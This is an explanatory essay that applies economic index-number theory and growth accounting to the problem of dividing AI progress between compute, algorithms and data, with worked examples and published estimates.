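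The credit also depends on how finely the researcher divides the causes. Suppose the better algorithms consist of two techniques that work only together. If the researcher counts them as two causes instead of one, compute's credit falls from 14 points to 12.7, although the technology is the same.

Some interactions come from how the test is scored. Percentage scores rise slowly near 0% and faster in the middle of the range, so any improvement looks bigger once another has raised the score from near 0%. Compute multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by 3.4, algorithms multiply them by 2.3, and both together multiply them by 7.8, almost exactly the product of the separate effects. On a log-odds scale, compute therefore receives 58–59% of the credit whichever is added first. An interaction may disappear on another scale, so it is worth checking for this before deciding how to divide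 it.

### Four index numbers

Statisticians met the same problem in the nineteenth century, when they tried to combine many price changes into one figure. It also arises when economists combine inputs. Suppose a firm rents computers and hires labour:

| | Year 0 | Year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 10 at $400 | 40 at $100 |
| Hours of labour | 400 at $10 | 400 at $10 |
| Total cost | $8,000 | $8,000 |

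The firm has four times as many computers and the same amount of labour. Its total input has grown by a factor of between 1 and 4, and the four standard formulas give three different answers. In the table, p is an input's price, q is its quantity and s is its share of cost. The subscripts show the year.

| Index | Formula | Growth of input |
|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀ | 20,000 / 8,000 = 2.5× |
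| Paasche | Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀ | 8,000 / 5,000 = 1.6× |
| Fisher | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | √(2.5 × 1.6) = 2× |
| Törnqvist | exp[ Σ ½(s₀ + s₁) × ln(q₁/q₀) ] | 4^½ × 1^½ = 2× |

The Laspeyres index values everything at the old prices, and the Paasche index values everything at the new ones. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, regard the two as equally plausible and recommend a symmetric average. The choice affects the productivity residual. If the firm's output doubled, measured productivity fell by 20% under Laspeyres, rose by 25% under Paasche, and stayed the same under Fisher and Törnqvist.

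In the test-score example, the state of the algorithms is analogous to prices because it determines how much extra compute raises the score. Valuing the compute with the old algorithms gives 10 points, as in a Laspeyres index, and valuing it with the new ones gives 18, as in a Paasche index. The Shapley value is the arithmetic mean of these two figures, whereas the Fisher index is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, and the Törnqvist index averages the weights.

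An index that shows a doubling from year 0 to year 1 should show a halving from year 1 to year 0. The Fisher index does this because it is the geometric mean of the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes. Their arithmetic mean gives 2.05 forwards and 0.51 backwards, which multiply to 1.05 instead of 1. Researchers who average compute-equivalent gains, which are also ratios, should therefore average the logarithms of the gains.

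### Which formulas are exact

Diewert (1976), in *Exact and superlative index numbers*, gave a stronger reason for preferring Fisher and Törnqvist. An index is exact for a production function if it always equals the true growth of that function when firms buy the cheapest mix of inputs. A function is flexible if it can match the level, slopes and curvature of any constant-returns function at a chosen point. Diewert called an index superlative if it is exact for a flexible function. Törnqvist is exact for the translog function, in which the logarithm of output is a quadratic function of the logarithms of the inputs. Fisher is exact for the square root of a quadratic:

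f(q) = √(q · Mq)

Here q is the list of input quantities, M is a symmetric table of coefficients, and the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up. Diewert and Shimizu prove the result for prices, and the proof for quantities is nearly the same. With the cheapest mix and constant returns, each price divided by total cost equals the input's marginal product divided by output. For this function, that means

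p / (p · q) = Mq / f²

Substituting this for both years into the square of the Fisher index gives

Fisher² = [p₀·q₁ / p₀·q₀] ÷ [p₁·q₀ / p₁·q₁] = [q₁·Mq₀ / f₀²] ÷ [q₀·Mq₁ / f₁²] = f₁² / f₀²

The cross terms cancel because M is symmetric. The firm in the example fits this case. Its output is the square root of the product of computers and hours, and it doubles from √4,000 to √16,000. The Laspeyres index overstates this growth because it gives the thirtieth extra computer the same value as the first, although the firm bought so many only because they had become cheap.

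There are infinitely many superlative formulas. According to the IMF's manual, the choice between Fisher, Törnqvist and Walsh generally matters little, because they give similar results when prices and quantities change little. Over long periods, their results can differ. *The Divisia approach to measuring output and productivity* (Oulton, 2022) compares the American economy of 1987 directly with that of 2019. Törnqvist gives growth of 2.35% a year, Fisher gives 2.89%, and an extreme superlative formula gives 5.36%.

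AI researchers have more reason to worry about this because training compute for frontier language models has grown about ten-thousandfold since 2020. Algorithmic efficiency also has no price, since nobody buys it by the unit. Researchers can therefore use Diewert's theorem to build an index of purchased inputs, such as those used in research, but not to divide credit between compute and algorithms.

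### Paths and chains

The Divisia index avoids choosing a base year by updating the weights continuously. At each moment its growth rate is

g_Q = Σ sᵢ × gᵢ

where sᵢ is the current share of input i and gᵢ is its growth rate. Solow's residual is output growth minus an index of this kind. To find the total change over several years, an economist adds up the growth along the route the economy took, so two routes with the same start and end can give different totals. Hulten (1973), in *Divisia index numbers*, analysed this path dependence. For an index of output, Oulton explains, it disappears if producers optimise and have constant returns to scale, because the weights then come from a single underlying function.

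Even then, the division of the total between causes still depends on the path. In the test-score example, let c and a measure how much of the compute increase and the algorithmic improvement has happened so far, each running from 0 to 1:

gain = 10c + 6a + 8ca

If compute and algorithmic efficiency rise in step, adding up their contributions moment by moment gives compute 14 points, the same as the Shapley value. If most of the algorithmic improvement comes early, so that c = a², compute gets 15.3 points. Two companies with identical starting and final models could therefore report different shares because one received its chips later.

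Statistical offices approximate the Divisia index by chaining, which means comparing each year with the one before and multiplying the results. The United States adopted a chained Fisher index for its national accounts in 1996 because fixed prices had become unworkable. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that the economy grew 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. Growth is higher at older prices because computers as powerful as those sold in 1998 would have cost far more in earlier years. Using an LSTM as the baseline for a modern model's efficiency inflates the gain in much the same way, because the LSTM's disadvantage grows with scale.

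Chaining makes the choice of formula matter less. In Oulton's data for 1987–2019, a Laspeyres index gives growth of 3.76% a year with fixed 1987 weights but 2.48% when chained, close to the 2.40% from a chained Fisher index. But chained components no longer add up to the chained total. Whelan shows that subtracting computer output from real GDP therefore understates growth in the rest of the economy.

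A chained index can also drift. Suppose that in year 2 the firm in the example goes back to 10 computers at $400. Laspeyres gives 2.5× for the first step and 0.625× for the second, so the chained index shows 56% more input than in year 0, although the two years are identical. Fisher correctly gives 2 × 0.5 = 1 here, but it can drift with three or more different periods. Drift is common with shop prices because households stock up during a sale and buy less for a while afterwards, so a monthly chained index may not return to its old level when prices do.

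The same thing can happen to a record of algorithmic improvements. Suppose a laboratory starts filtering its web text while its training runs are small, and halves the compute it needs. Years later, when its runs are much larger, it cuts compute by another third by going back to unfiltered text. This reversal is plausible because Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models do better without a filter. Multiplying the gains gives 2 × 1.5 = 3×, although the laboratory is using its original method again. Each saving was real at the scale where the laboratory measured it, but their product doesn't compare the first method with the last at any single scale.

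### Forward and backward comparisons

How much more compute would 2020 methods need to match 2024 models, and how much less would 2024 methods need to match 2020 models? Anson Ho raises this question in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* and observes that people often conflate the two quantities. Suppose a developer used 1 unit of compute for its 2020 model and 100 units for its 2024 model:

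| Model to match | Compute with 2020 methods | Compute with 2024 methods | Efficiency gain | Gain per year | Efficiency's share of logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 model | 1 | 0.25 | 4× | 1.4× | 23% |
| 2024 model | 1,600 | 100 | 16× | 2.0× | 38% |

The answers differ because the fraction of compute that the new methods save depends on the level of capability, and each comparison fixes that level at a different year's value. Laspeyres and Paasche indexes also differ because they hold another variable fixed at different years' values. The answers would agree if the new methods saved the same fraction of compute at every level of capability. But the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, has been measured to grow as the error falls.

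Economists have a formal version of this comparison. A Malmquist index measures productivity relative to one period's technology, so any two periods give two indexes. Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers*, proved that for translog technologies the geometric mean of the two equals the Törnqvist productivity index, corrected for returns to scale. In the AI example the geometric mean is 8×, which is a reasonable summary, but most decisions require one of the original numbers. A regulator who wants to know how cheaply someone could now reproduce the 2020 model needs the 4×. A historian asking whether the developer could have reached the 2024 model with chips alone needs the 16×.

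The 16× is much harder to measure, because it would take a training run sixteen times the size of the 2024 one. If the old method stops improving before it reaches the new model's performance, no amount of compute is enough, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as undefined. Estimates can become extreme near that point. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimates how fast the compute needed for a given accuracy fell on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The requirement halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84% and every 0.7 months for 88%. The last figure would mean an efficiency gain of more than 200,000× a year, which reflects the limits of the older models more than the pace of research.

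### Shapley estimates for vision and language

Erdil and Besiroglu brought Shapley values into this field. They fitted a model that predicts accuracy from compute, the number of training images and the year, then averaged each one's contribution over all six orders of changing the three. In 2024, Ho and colleagues did the same for language models, dividing the change in error on text among four causes: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. The table combines the last two under "algorithms".

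| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute (vision) or parameters (language) | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision: AlexNet to ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | – |
| Vision: AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| Vision: ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Language: 2012 recurrent network to 2016 LSTM | 41% | 13% | 47% |
| Language: 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| Language: 2018 Transformer to GPT-2 | 5% | 49% | 46% |

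In vision, algorithms account for roughly 25–70% of the improvement, about as much as compute. In language they account for 5–40%, and larger models and datasets account for the rest. In both fields, the share from algorithms is smaller among later models. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their analysis with log-odds instead of accuracy, and the shares hardly changed. For the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-e, the share from algorithms was 42% with accuracy and 40% with log-odds.

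These estimates describe the past and depend on the fitted equations. Both studies use the passage of time to represent algorithmic progress, so two years that include a major invention get the same credit as any other two years. In the language study, for example, the decomposition attributes 79% of the improvement between a 2016 LSTM and a 2018 Transformer to extra parameters and only 21% to algorithms, even though the developers had replaced the whole architecture. Any selection bias in the regressions would also bias the estimates.

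### Share of performance and rate of efficiency growth

The same language study reports that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This rate is consistent with algorithms contributing as little as 5%, because it describes the methods alone, while the share also depends on how much compute developers added. If efficiency and compute both triple in a year, each accounts for half of the logarithmic growth in effective compute. If compute grows thirtyfold instead, efficiency's share falls to 24%, although researchers made the same discoveries.

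Ho and colleagues' longer-run figures work the same way. They extrapolate that better algorithms multiplied effective compute by 22,000 between 2014 and 2023, while training compute grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% of the combined growth and compute for 58%. The Shapley shares for particular pairs of models differ because they measure reductions in prediction error, not logarithms of effective compute, and because each pair has its own dates and sizes. For example, the 2018 Transformer and GPT-2 are only about a year apart, so algorithms had little time to improve while the model and its dataset grew enormously.

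A fall in algorithms' share is therefore no evidence that research is slowing down. Ho and colleagues checked whether the pace changed by splitting their data at each year from 2016 to 2020. Efficiency grew faster after the split in every case, though usually only slightly. They think algorithms' share fell because spending on compute accelerated. If spending grew fast enough, the share could be 5% even while algorithms were improving faster than in any earlier period.

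### Lists of innovations

Researchers often explain algorithmic progress by listing innovations and multiplying their gains. To test whether this works, Gundlach and colleagues ran an ablation experiment on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. A newer activation function (the step that lets a network represent curved relationships) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and moving a normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, by 1.87.

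They then reverted four components at once to approximate the Transformer of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55× as efficient as this older one, but the measured gain was 1.33×. For the modern Transformer over an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Dividing the LSTM figures by the Transformer figures gives a gain of about 6× from the LSTM to the older Transformer, whether predicted or measured, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the four later refinements.

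The size of the shortfall is uncertain because these measured gains come from curves fitted across many model sizes, whereas individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×. Both are still below the predictions, which therefore seem too high, at least for very small models.

Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T, because its other parts were designed for a modern engine. In the test-score example, removing the extra compute from the finished model lowers the score by 18 points, and removing the better algorithms lowers it by 14. These losses add up to 32 points, but the total gain was only 24. Ablations double-count like this whenever components depend on each other. They can also undercount. If two techniques both prevent unstable training, removing either one does little harm while the other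 remains, so ablations would make both look useless.

A published list usually mixes gains measured against different baselines, so it is hard to tell which error dominates. Even Gundlach and colleagues multiplied in three gains from other studies to reach their small-scale total of 76×. If those three gains shrank in the same proportion as the ablation gains did, on a logarithmic scale, the total would be about 36×, leaving even more of the 22,000× unexplained at small scale.

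Estimates of the credit due to a single innovation vary just as widely. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer was worth 7.2× (95% interval: 3.3× to 46×), or about a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% to the move from LSTMs to Transformers in their decomposition.

A better procedure is to train models with the complete old and new recipes, measure the total gain, and then divide it among the components. A full Shapley division of four components requires testing 16 combinations, which is feasible with small models. Ten components would require 1,024, so a laboratory would have to test a random sample of the orders in which components can be added, or treat closely related techniques as one.

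## Adjusting compute and data for quality

No formula for dividing credit can correct a badly measured input. If a laboratory replaces its chips with better ones and a researcher counts only the number of chips, the improvement ends up in the residual and looks like better algorithms. Economists argued at length about this problem after *The Explanation of Productivity Change* (Jorgenson and Griliches, 1967) proposed that measurement errors accounted for almost all of the American productivity residual.

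### The residual that nearly disappeared

They began with a conventional calculation for the private US economy from 1945 to 1965. Output grew about 3.5% a year, and growth in inputs explained roughly half of that. They then corrected the data in five steps, each building on the one before:

| Correction | Residual (% a year) | Share of output growth explained by inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 52% |
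| Combining goods and inputs with up-to-date weights | 1.49 | 54% |
| Better prices for buildings and equipment | 1.41 | 61% |
| How intensively firms used workers and machines | 0.96 | 72% |
| Weighting capital by its rental cost | 0.58 | 83% |
| Weighting workers by education | 0.10 | 97% |

The last correction shows how the method works. In 1959, an hour's work by an American man with four years of college cost about three times as much as an hour by a man with at most four years of schooling, so Jorgenson and Griliches counted it as three times as much labour. As educated workers replaced less educated ones, labour input rose even when total hours did not. Within capital, they similarly gave more weight to a machine that wears out in a few years than to land of the same value, because the machine has to earn more each year.

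They also require any quality adjustment to use separate evidence of how much more the better input produces, such as its wage or rental price. If statisticians instead infer a machine's quality from the productivity growth that followed its arrival, they eliminate the residual by definition and learn nothing.

Edward Denison had estimated a residual of 1.37% a year for 1950–62. His 1969 paper, *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis*, compared the two calculations line by line. The choice of years explained 0.20 points of the 1.27-point gap, and Denison's allowance for the changing age and sex of the workforce explained 0.11. Newer data widened the gap slightly. Of the 1.01 percentage points that remained, 0.58 came from the adjustment for how intensively firms used capital.

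Jorgenson and Griliches had no data on how long most capital was in use, so they applied the trend in the electricity consumption of factory motors to all capital and land, including houses. Denison calculated that this extension raised the adjustment's contribution from 0.03 points to 0.58. He added that even if families were spending more time at home, official output figures did not count that as extra housing, so it made no sense to count it as extra input.

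Denison also rejected their prices for business equipment. They had replaced the official price index with one for consumer durables, which raised the measured growth of the equipment stock from 4.1% to 5.6% a year. But factories mass-produce televisions and kitchen appliances and make much business equipment to order, so the prices of consumer durables are poor evidence about the prices of business equipment.

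The exchange ran until May 1972, when the US government's *Survey of Current Business* devoted part of an issue to it. Ramey (2021), in *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity*, writes that Jorgenson and Griliches moved towards Denison's position, although the two sides still disagreed about how to measure capital. Griliches (1988), in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, reported that the share of productivity growth he and Jorgenson could explain fell from 94% to 43% once they had conceded most of the utilisation adjustment.

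That is still a large share to recover through better measurement. BEA traces the method behind today's official accounts to the 1967 paper. Part of any residual is input quality that nobody has measured yet. In AI, this applies to compute, data, and the researchers and experiments that produce new algorithms. But a smaller residual isn't necessarily more accurate. Griliches pointed out that in the 1970s capital grew faster in many industries while output growth did not pick up. Growth accounting then attributed more of output growth to capital, which did not help economists understand the slowdown.

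### What a FLOP count leaves out

Jorgenson and Griliches illustrated the choice of unit with fuel. A ton of one fuel may give much more heat than a ton of another, so a factory that burns fuel for heat should measure it in units of heat. The same reasoning supports counting compute in operations. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, measured the American stock of computing hardware in operations per second instead of dollars. Almost all of the stock's enormous growth came from the falling price of an operation, while spending grew modestly. Measuring the stock by spending would have missed most of that growth and left it in the residual.

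Chips with the same peak speed can do different amounts of useful work. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both peak at about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80, and its bandwidth (the rate at which it moves data in and out of memory) is 43% higher. An H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. If a calculation needs fewer operations per byte than that, the arithmetic units are idle some of the time, and faster memory speeds up the work even if the chip's peak speed stays the same.

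More memory can reduce the number of operations needed to train a model. A developer short of memory may discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later, which can increase the number of operations by as much as a third. On a chip with more memory, the developer can skip the repetition. A researcher who counts every operation the hardware performs will then record less compute for the same model and attribute the saving to better algorithms. An estimate based on the size of the model and its dataset leaves out the repeated work, so the extra memory doesn't affect it.

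Lower numerical precision causes a different error, because counting operations misses the savings it brings. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but with larger rounding errors. Suppose a developer switches to 8 bits and gets an equally good model in a little over half the time. The run costs a little over half as much, but the number of operations hasn't changed, so measured training compute and algorithmic efficiency stay the same. If the rounding errors had made the model slightly worse, measured efficiency would have fallen.

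Economists would handle these differences by weighting each kind of chip by its price. Griliches first tried this in the 1950s with fertiliser. An existing series added up the nitrogen, phosphoric acid and potash in fertilisers as if a pound of each were worth the same. He compared the prices of different mixtures and estimated that the weights should be about 3.5, 2 and 1. The technique, called hedonic regression, could also give weights for a chip's speed, memory and bandwidth.

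Such corrections can be large. Griliches recalled in a later lecture that the US national accounts treated computer prices as unchanged until 1986, when BEA introduced a hedonic index that fell by about 15% a year or more. At that rate, constant spending buys at least 18% more computing each year. But chip prices are imperfect weights for AI training because they also reflect shortages and the chip's value for running finished models, where bandwidth often matters more than in training.

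### Idle chips and better chips

Outsiders often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and an assumed utilisation rate (the fraction of peak speed the chips achieve). For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second could perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. At 40% utilisation, they would perform 3.5 × 10²⁵.

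Suppose a company's engineers raise utilisation from 30% to 45% over three years, and a researcher assumes 40% throughout. The researcher will underestimate the growth of compute by a factor of 1.5, and so overestimate the growth of algorithmic efficiency by about 14% a year. A constant proportional error would affect the estimated level of compute but not its growth.

The economists Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball dealt with the same problem in a 2006 study of American industries. When a firm suddenly needs more output, its staff work longer and harder, and its machines run for longer. Statisticians can observe only the hours, so the economists inferred effort and machine use from changes in hours per worker. This method is more convincing than applying the trend in factory motors to houses, because it rests on an account of how firms behave and the adjustment can vary between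 industries.

Overtime hours can indicate how heavily a firm is using its workers, but chips have no equivalent measure. A data centre's electricity use gives some indication of how busy its chips are, but chips also draw power while they wait for data. Developers can log the operations their chips perform. If they published those logs, the error from misjudging how busy the chips were would largely disappear.

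Griliches suggested treating the supply of machine-hours as a separate activity from the production that uses them. In AI, engineers turn chips into operations, which researchers then turn into capability. Higher utilisation yields more operations from the same chips, so it should raise the measured supply of compute and leave algorithmic efficiency unchanged.

Economists call progress embodied when firms can benefit from it only by buying new machines. Jorgenson and Griliches proposed counting each year's machines as a separate input, weighted by what those machines earn. Measuring compute in operations already makes much of this adjustment, because a faster chip performs more of them.

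Counting operations also avoids the common mistake of judging older chips by their price. When a better chip comes out, older chips lose resale value but still perform as many operations as before. A company that valued its chips at resale prices would wrongly conclude that its capacity to train models had shrunk. Griliches made the same argument about farm tractors, whose market value fell partly because newer ones were better.

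Software for a particular chip is harder to classify. FlashAttention-3, released in 2024, reorganises a Transformer's attention step to suit the H100 chip. It performs essentially the same calculation but reaches up to 75% of the chip's peak speed, compared with about 35% for the previous version. Douglas and Verstyuk classify this kind of gain as technical progress that makes computing capital more effective, and note that economists treat software as capital.

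A reasonable rule is to count a gain as part of compute if it disappears when the developer moves to another kind of chip, and as part of algorithmic efficiency if the method needs fewer operations on any chip. Under this rule, FlashAttention-3 belongs mostly with compute and the Chinchilla correction with algorithms. Training with 8-bit numbers doesn't fit either category well, because it requires both a chip that handles them quickly and a training method that tolerates rounding errors. Any split of that gain between compute and algorithms is a convention, as it is whenever causes work only together.

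### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

Data quality is probably a larger omission from the accounts than chip quality. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Anson Ho, in his review for Epoch AI, largely accepts this, though he isn't sure the numbers support it.

The argument starts from how little model design has changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency had grown 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts and newer versions of several components, but Ho doubts these changes could explain a factor of a million. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 2 are even more alike in design, yet Qwen3 performs far better.

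Training data changed a great deal as developers moved from largely unfiltered web pages to heavily processed text and synthetic examples aimed at the tasks they wanted models to perform. Surge AI, a training data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on synthetic text written like a textbook, did unusually well for their size. Ho adds that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do, because those algorithms deliver larger gains only when compute grows.

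Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Companies' spending on data shows that they expect the data to help, but not how much of the improvement it caused. The comparisons between models also depend on benchmark scores, which rise when the training data resembles the benchmark. Ho's own 2024 regression attributed most efficiency gains to better use of data, but he calls this very weak support because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

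However, several studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. The change from LSTMs to Transformers explains much of the gain up to 2023 without any improvement in data. For more recent progress, data and algorithms are hard to separate. For example, a reinforcement learning method for mathematics needs a large set of problems with checkable answers, and those problems are much more useful to a developer that has a working method. The evidence supports a large role for data since about 2023, but does not show that data accounts for most of the gain.

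### Building a measure of data quality

A quality-adjusted data input would be the amount of data multiplied by its quality:

D* = q × D

Here D is the number of tokens in the new dataset, q is the number of reference-text tokens that would be as useful as one new token, and D* is the quality-adjusted number of tokens. Jorgenson and Griliches could estimate the quality of labour from wages. Most training text has no comparable price, because developers collect web pages for free and the price of licensed text depends partly on legal bargaining. Researchers would have to estimate q by training the same model on the new dataset and, separately, on the reference text.

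Suppose the latest training recipe needs 1 unit of compute to reach a level of performance that took 10 units with the old one. A laboratory then trains with the new algorithms on the old data and needs 4 units to reach the same level. The new algorithms reduced the compute requirement by a factor of 2.5, and the new data reduced it by a further factor of 4. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 60% of the gain. If a researcher instead subtracted the gains from a list of known inventions and attributed the rest to data quality, this would break the rule about fresh evidence, because q would be the old residual renamed.

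The measurement also needs a fixed set of tasks and a stated scale. Mohri and colleagues found that a filter that helps a small model can hurt a large one, so q can be above 1 at one scale and below 1 at another. For some tasks, q may have no finite value because a model can't learn them from any amount of reference text. For example, ordinary web pages contain few complete records of somebody finding and fixing a fault in a large program.

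No published index of this kind appears to exist for the data that frontier developers use. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project, comes closest for public data. It fixes the model and training code and has teams compete to choose the best text, which isolates the effect of data at several scales. But it covers only pre-training, and companies rarely disclose what they train on.

### The teacher's compute

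Some of the best training data comes from other models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took about 3% of BERT's compute, but it could not have been made without BERT, so the two together took about 103%. Counting only the student's training would make distillation appear to cut the compute requirement by a factor of more than 30.

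Researchers usually count only the student's training and omit the teacher, which is also an input. Griliches described a similar mistake in the American productivity statistics. After 1986, statisticians adjusted the computer industry's output for quality, but not the semiconductors it bought. They therefore overestimated computer makers' productivity growth, because part of the improvement had come from their suppliers.

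Suppose a student takes 1 unit of compute to train and matches a model that took 30 units with the old method. That larger model is also the teacher, and the company uses it to train ten students:

| Charge for the teacher's training | Student's total compute | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 30× |
| An equal share among ten students (3 units) | 4 | 7.5× |
| The whole cost (30 units) | 31 | None (0.97×) |

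Counting none of the teacher's training compute makes sense when the question is what somebody can do now that the teacher exists. A regulator who wants to know how soon small companies could copy a dangerous capability should not add 30 units of compute that those companies will never have to use. If the developer has released the teacher or sells access to it, the compute already used to train it no longer limits anyone.

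The equal share suits a company that wants to know how much compute its range of models takes. Ten students and their teacher take 40 units in total, whereas training ten such models with the old method would take 300. But the share depends on how many students the company eventually trains. With twenty students, the share falls to 1.5 units and the gain rises to 12×, although the method is the same. The company may also sell access to the teacher, and there is no single correct way to divide the teacher's compute between teaching and sales. An analyst can avoid the problem by reporting the total for the whole family of models.

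A developer trying to reach a new level of capability has no existing teacher to distill from, so the compute used to train one should be counted in full. Ho explains in a note to his review that if a company's largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed for the company's existing capabilities, but it doesn't let another run of that size reach higher ones. Anyone asking whether AI could keep improving on a fixed stock of chips should therefore not extrapolate a 30-fold saving from distillation.

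The table also leaves out the compute needed to run the teacher. A model uses roughly 2 operations per parameter to process or write a token, and about 6 to train on one. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student, it uses 20 operations to write a token for every 6 the student uses to learn from it. A student trained entirely on its teacher's text would then need 3.3 units of compute for writing and 1 for training. Adding the equal share of the teacher's training, 3 units, brings the total to 7.3 and reduces the gain from 7.5× to 4.1×.

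Developers can improve synthetic data by checking the answers and keeping only the correct ones. The student model then trains on better answers than the teacher model typically produces, so it may outperform the teacher on tasks with checkable answers. But if the developer keeps one answer in four, each useful token takes four times as much compute to produce. An analyst who adds this compute to the inputs must not also count the same improvement as higher data quality.

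Distillation may affect estimates at the frontier too. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5. If it did, the usual calculation would count some of the gains from GPT-4.5's training as improvements in o3's methods.

### Missing post-training compute

Public compute figures mainly cover pre-training, but benchmark scores measure the finished model. Suppose a company spends 10 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on post-training one year, and 10 on each the next. Matching the second model with the first year's methods would have taken 6 times the first year's compute. A researcher who sees only the pre-training figures will conclude that compute stayed the same and efficiency rose 6-fold. But total compute rose from 11 units to 20, or about 1.8-fold, so efficiency rose only 3.3-fold.

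Epoch AI's review lists rough 2023 calculations by Tom Davidson and colleagues, who estimated that individual post-training improvements usually helped as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. Researchers can't convert these gains into an annual rate without knowing when developers adopted each technique, how far the gains overlap and how much compute the techniques took.

Adding pre-training and post-training operations also assumes that they are equally useful. That would be roughly true if a company had divided its compute so that one more unit helped as much in either stage. It is less likely while companies are rapidly moving compute into post-training because the returns there are higher. Following Jorgenson and Griliches, the analyst should weight the two by how much an extra unit of each improves the model. Only the developer could run the experiments needed to estimate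 those weights.

Outsiders can check how much the compute missing from published figures might matter. If it were always the same fraction of the total, estimates of efficiency growth would still be correct. But if post-training, data generation and a share of the compute used to train teacher models rose from 10% of the published figure to 300% of it in two years, total compute would have grown 3.6 times as much as the published figures suggest. A measured efficiency gain of 3× a year would then fall to 1.6×.

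## Measuring output by capability scores and prices

Errors in measuring output end up in the residual, just as errors in measuring inputs do. Researchers who estimate algorithmic efficiency usually measure output by how well a model predicts text, by an index fitted to many benchmarks, or by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Economists can also use prices, treating a cheaper answer of the same quality as more output. These methods give different growth rates for the same models, and some popular findings, such as the acceleration of progress since 2024, depend partly on the choice of units.

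### Prediction error

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the correct token gets probability p, the model's error on that token, called the loss, is −ln p. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and zero when p is 1. Researchers can use a scaling law to convert a reduction in average loss over a fixed collection of text into an equivalent amount of compute.

Converting loss into compute becomes unstable near the lowest loss any model could reach. In the LSTM experiments, the researchers put this floor at 1.9. With their exponent for a modern Transformer, cutting the loss from 2.1 to 2.0 takes about 1,700 times as much compute. If the floor is 1.8, the same cut takes only 78 times as much. Refitting the curve with the lower floor would change the exponent and narrow the gap between these estimates, but nobody can observe the floor directly.

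Loss also doesn't reflect much of the recent progress, because companies use post-training to make models better at tasks rather than at predicting web pages. Outsiders can't compare losses between developers who split text into tokens differently, and the leading companies rarely publish theirs.

### An index fitted across benchmarks

Benchmark scores are closer to what people want from a model, but each benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would both score zero on a research-level mathematics test, although GPT-3 is far more capable. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests using item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Ho and colleagues set out the underlying model in their 2025 paper:

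score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability.

On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, a model with capability 2 scores 50%, one with 2.5 scores 73%, and one with 4 scores 98%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if scores from enough other models link their benchmarks. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

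Benchmark scores don't determine the scale on which capability is measured. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho's team therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. The published ECI uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at about 130 and GPT-5 at about 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, this doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

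There is a less obvious freedom too. Let C* = e^C and D* = e^D. The model then becomes

score = C*^α / (C*^α + D*^α)

This formula predicts exactly the same scores. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on the original scale, which is equivalent to improving by a factor of e^0.55, or about 1.7, each year on the new one. The benchmark data can't show whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially, because both fit equally well.

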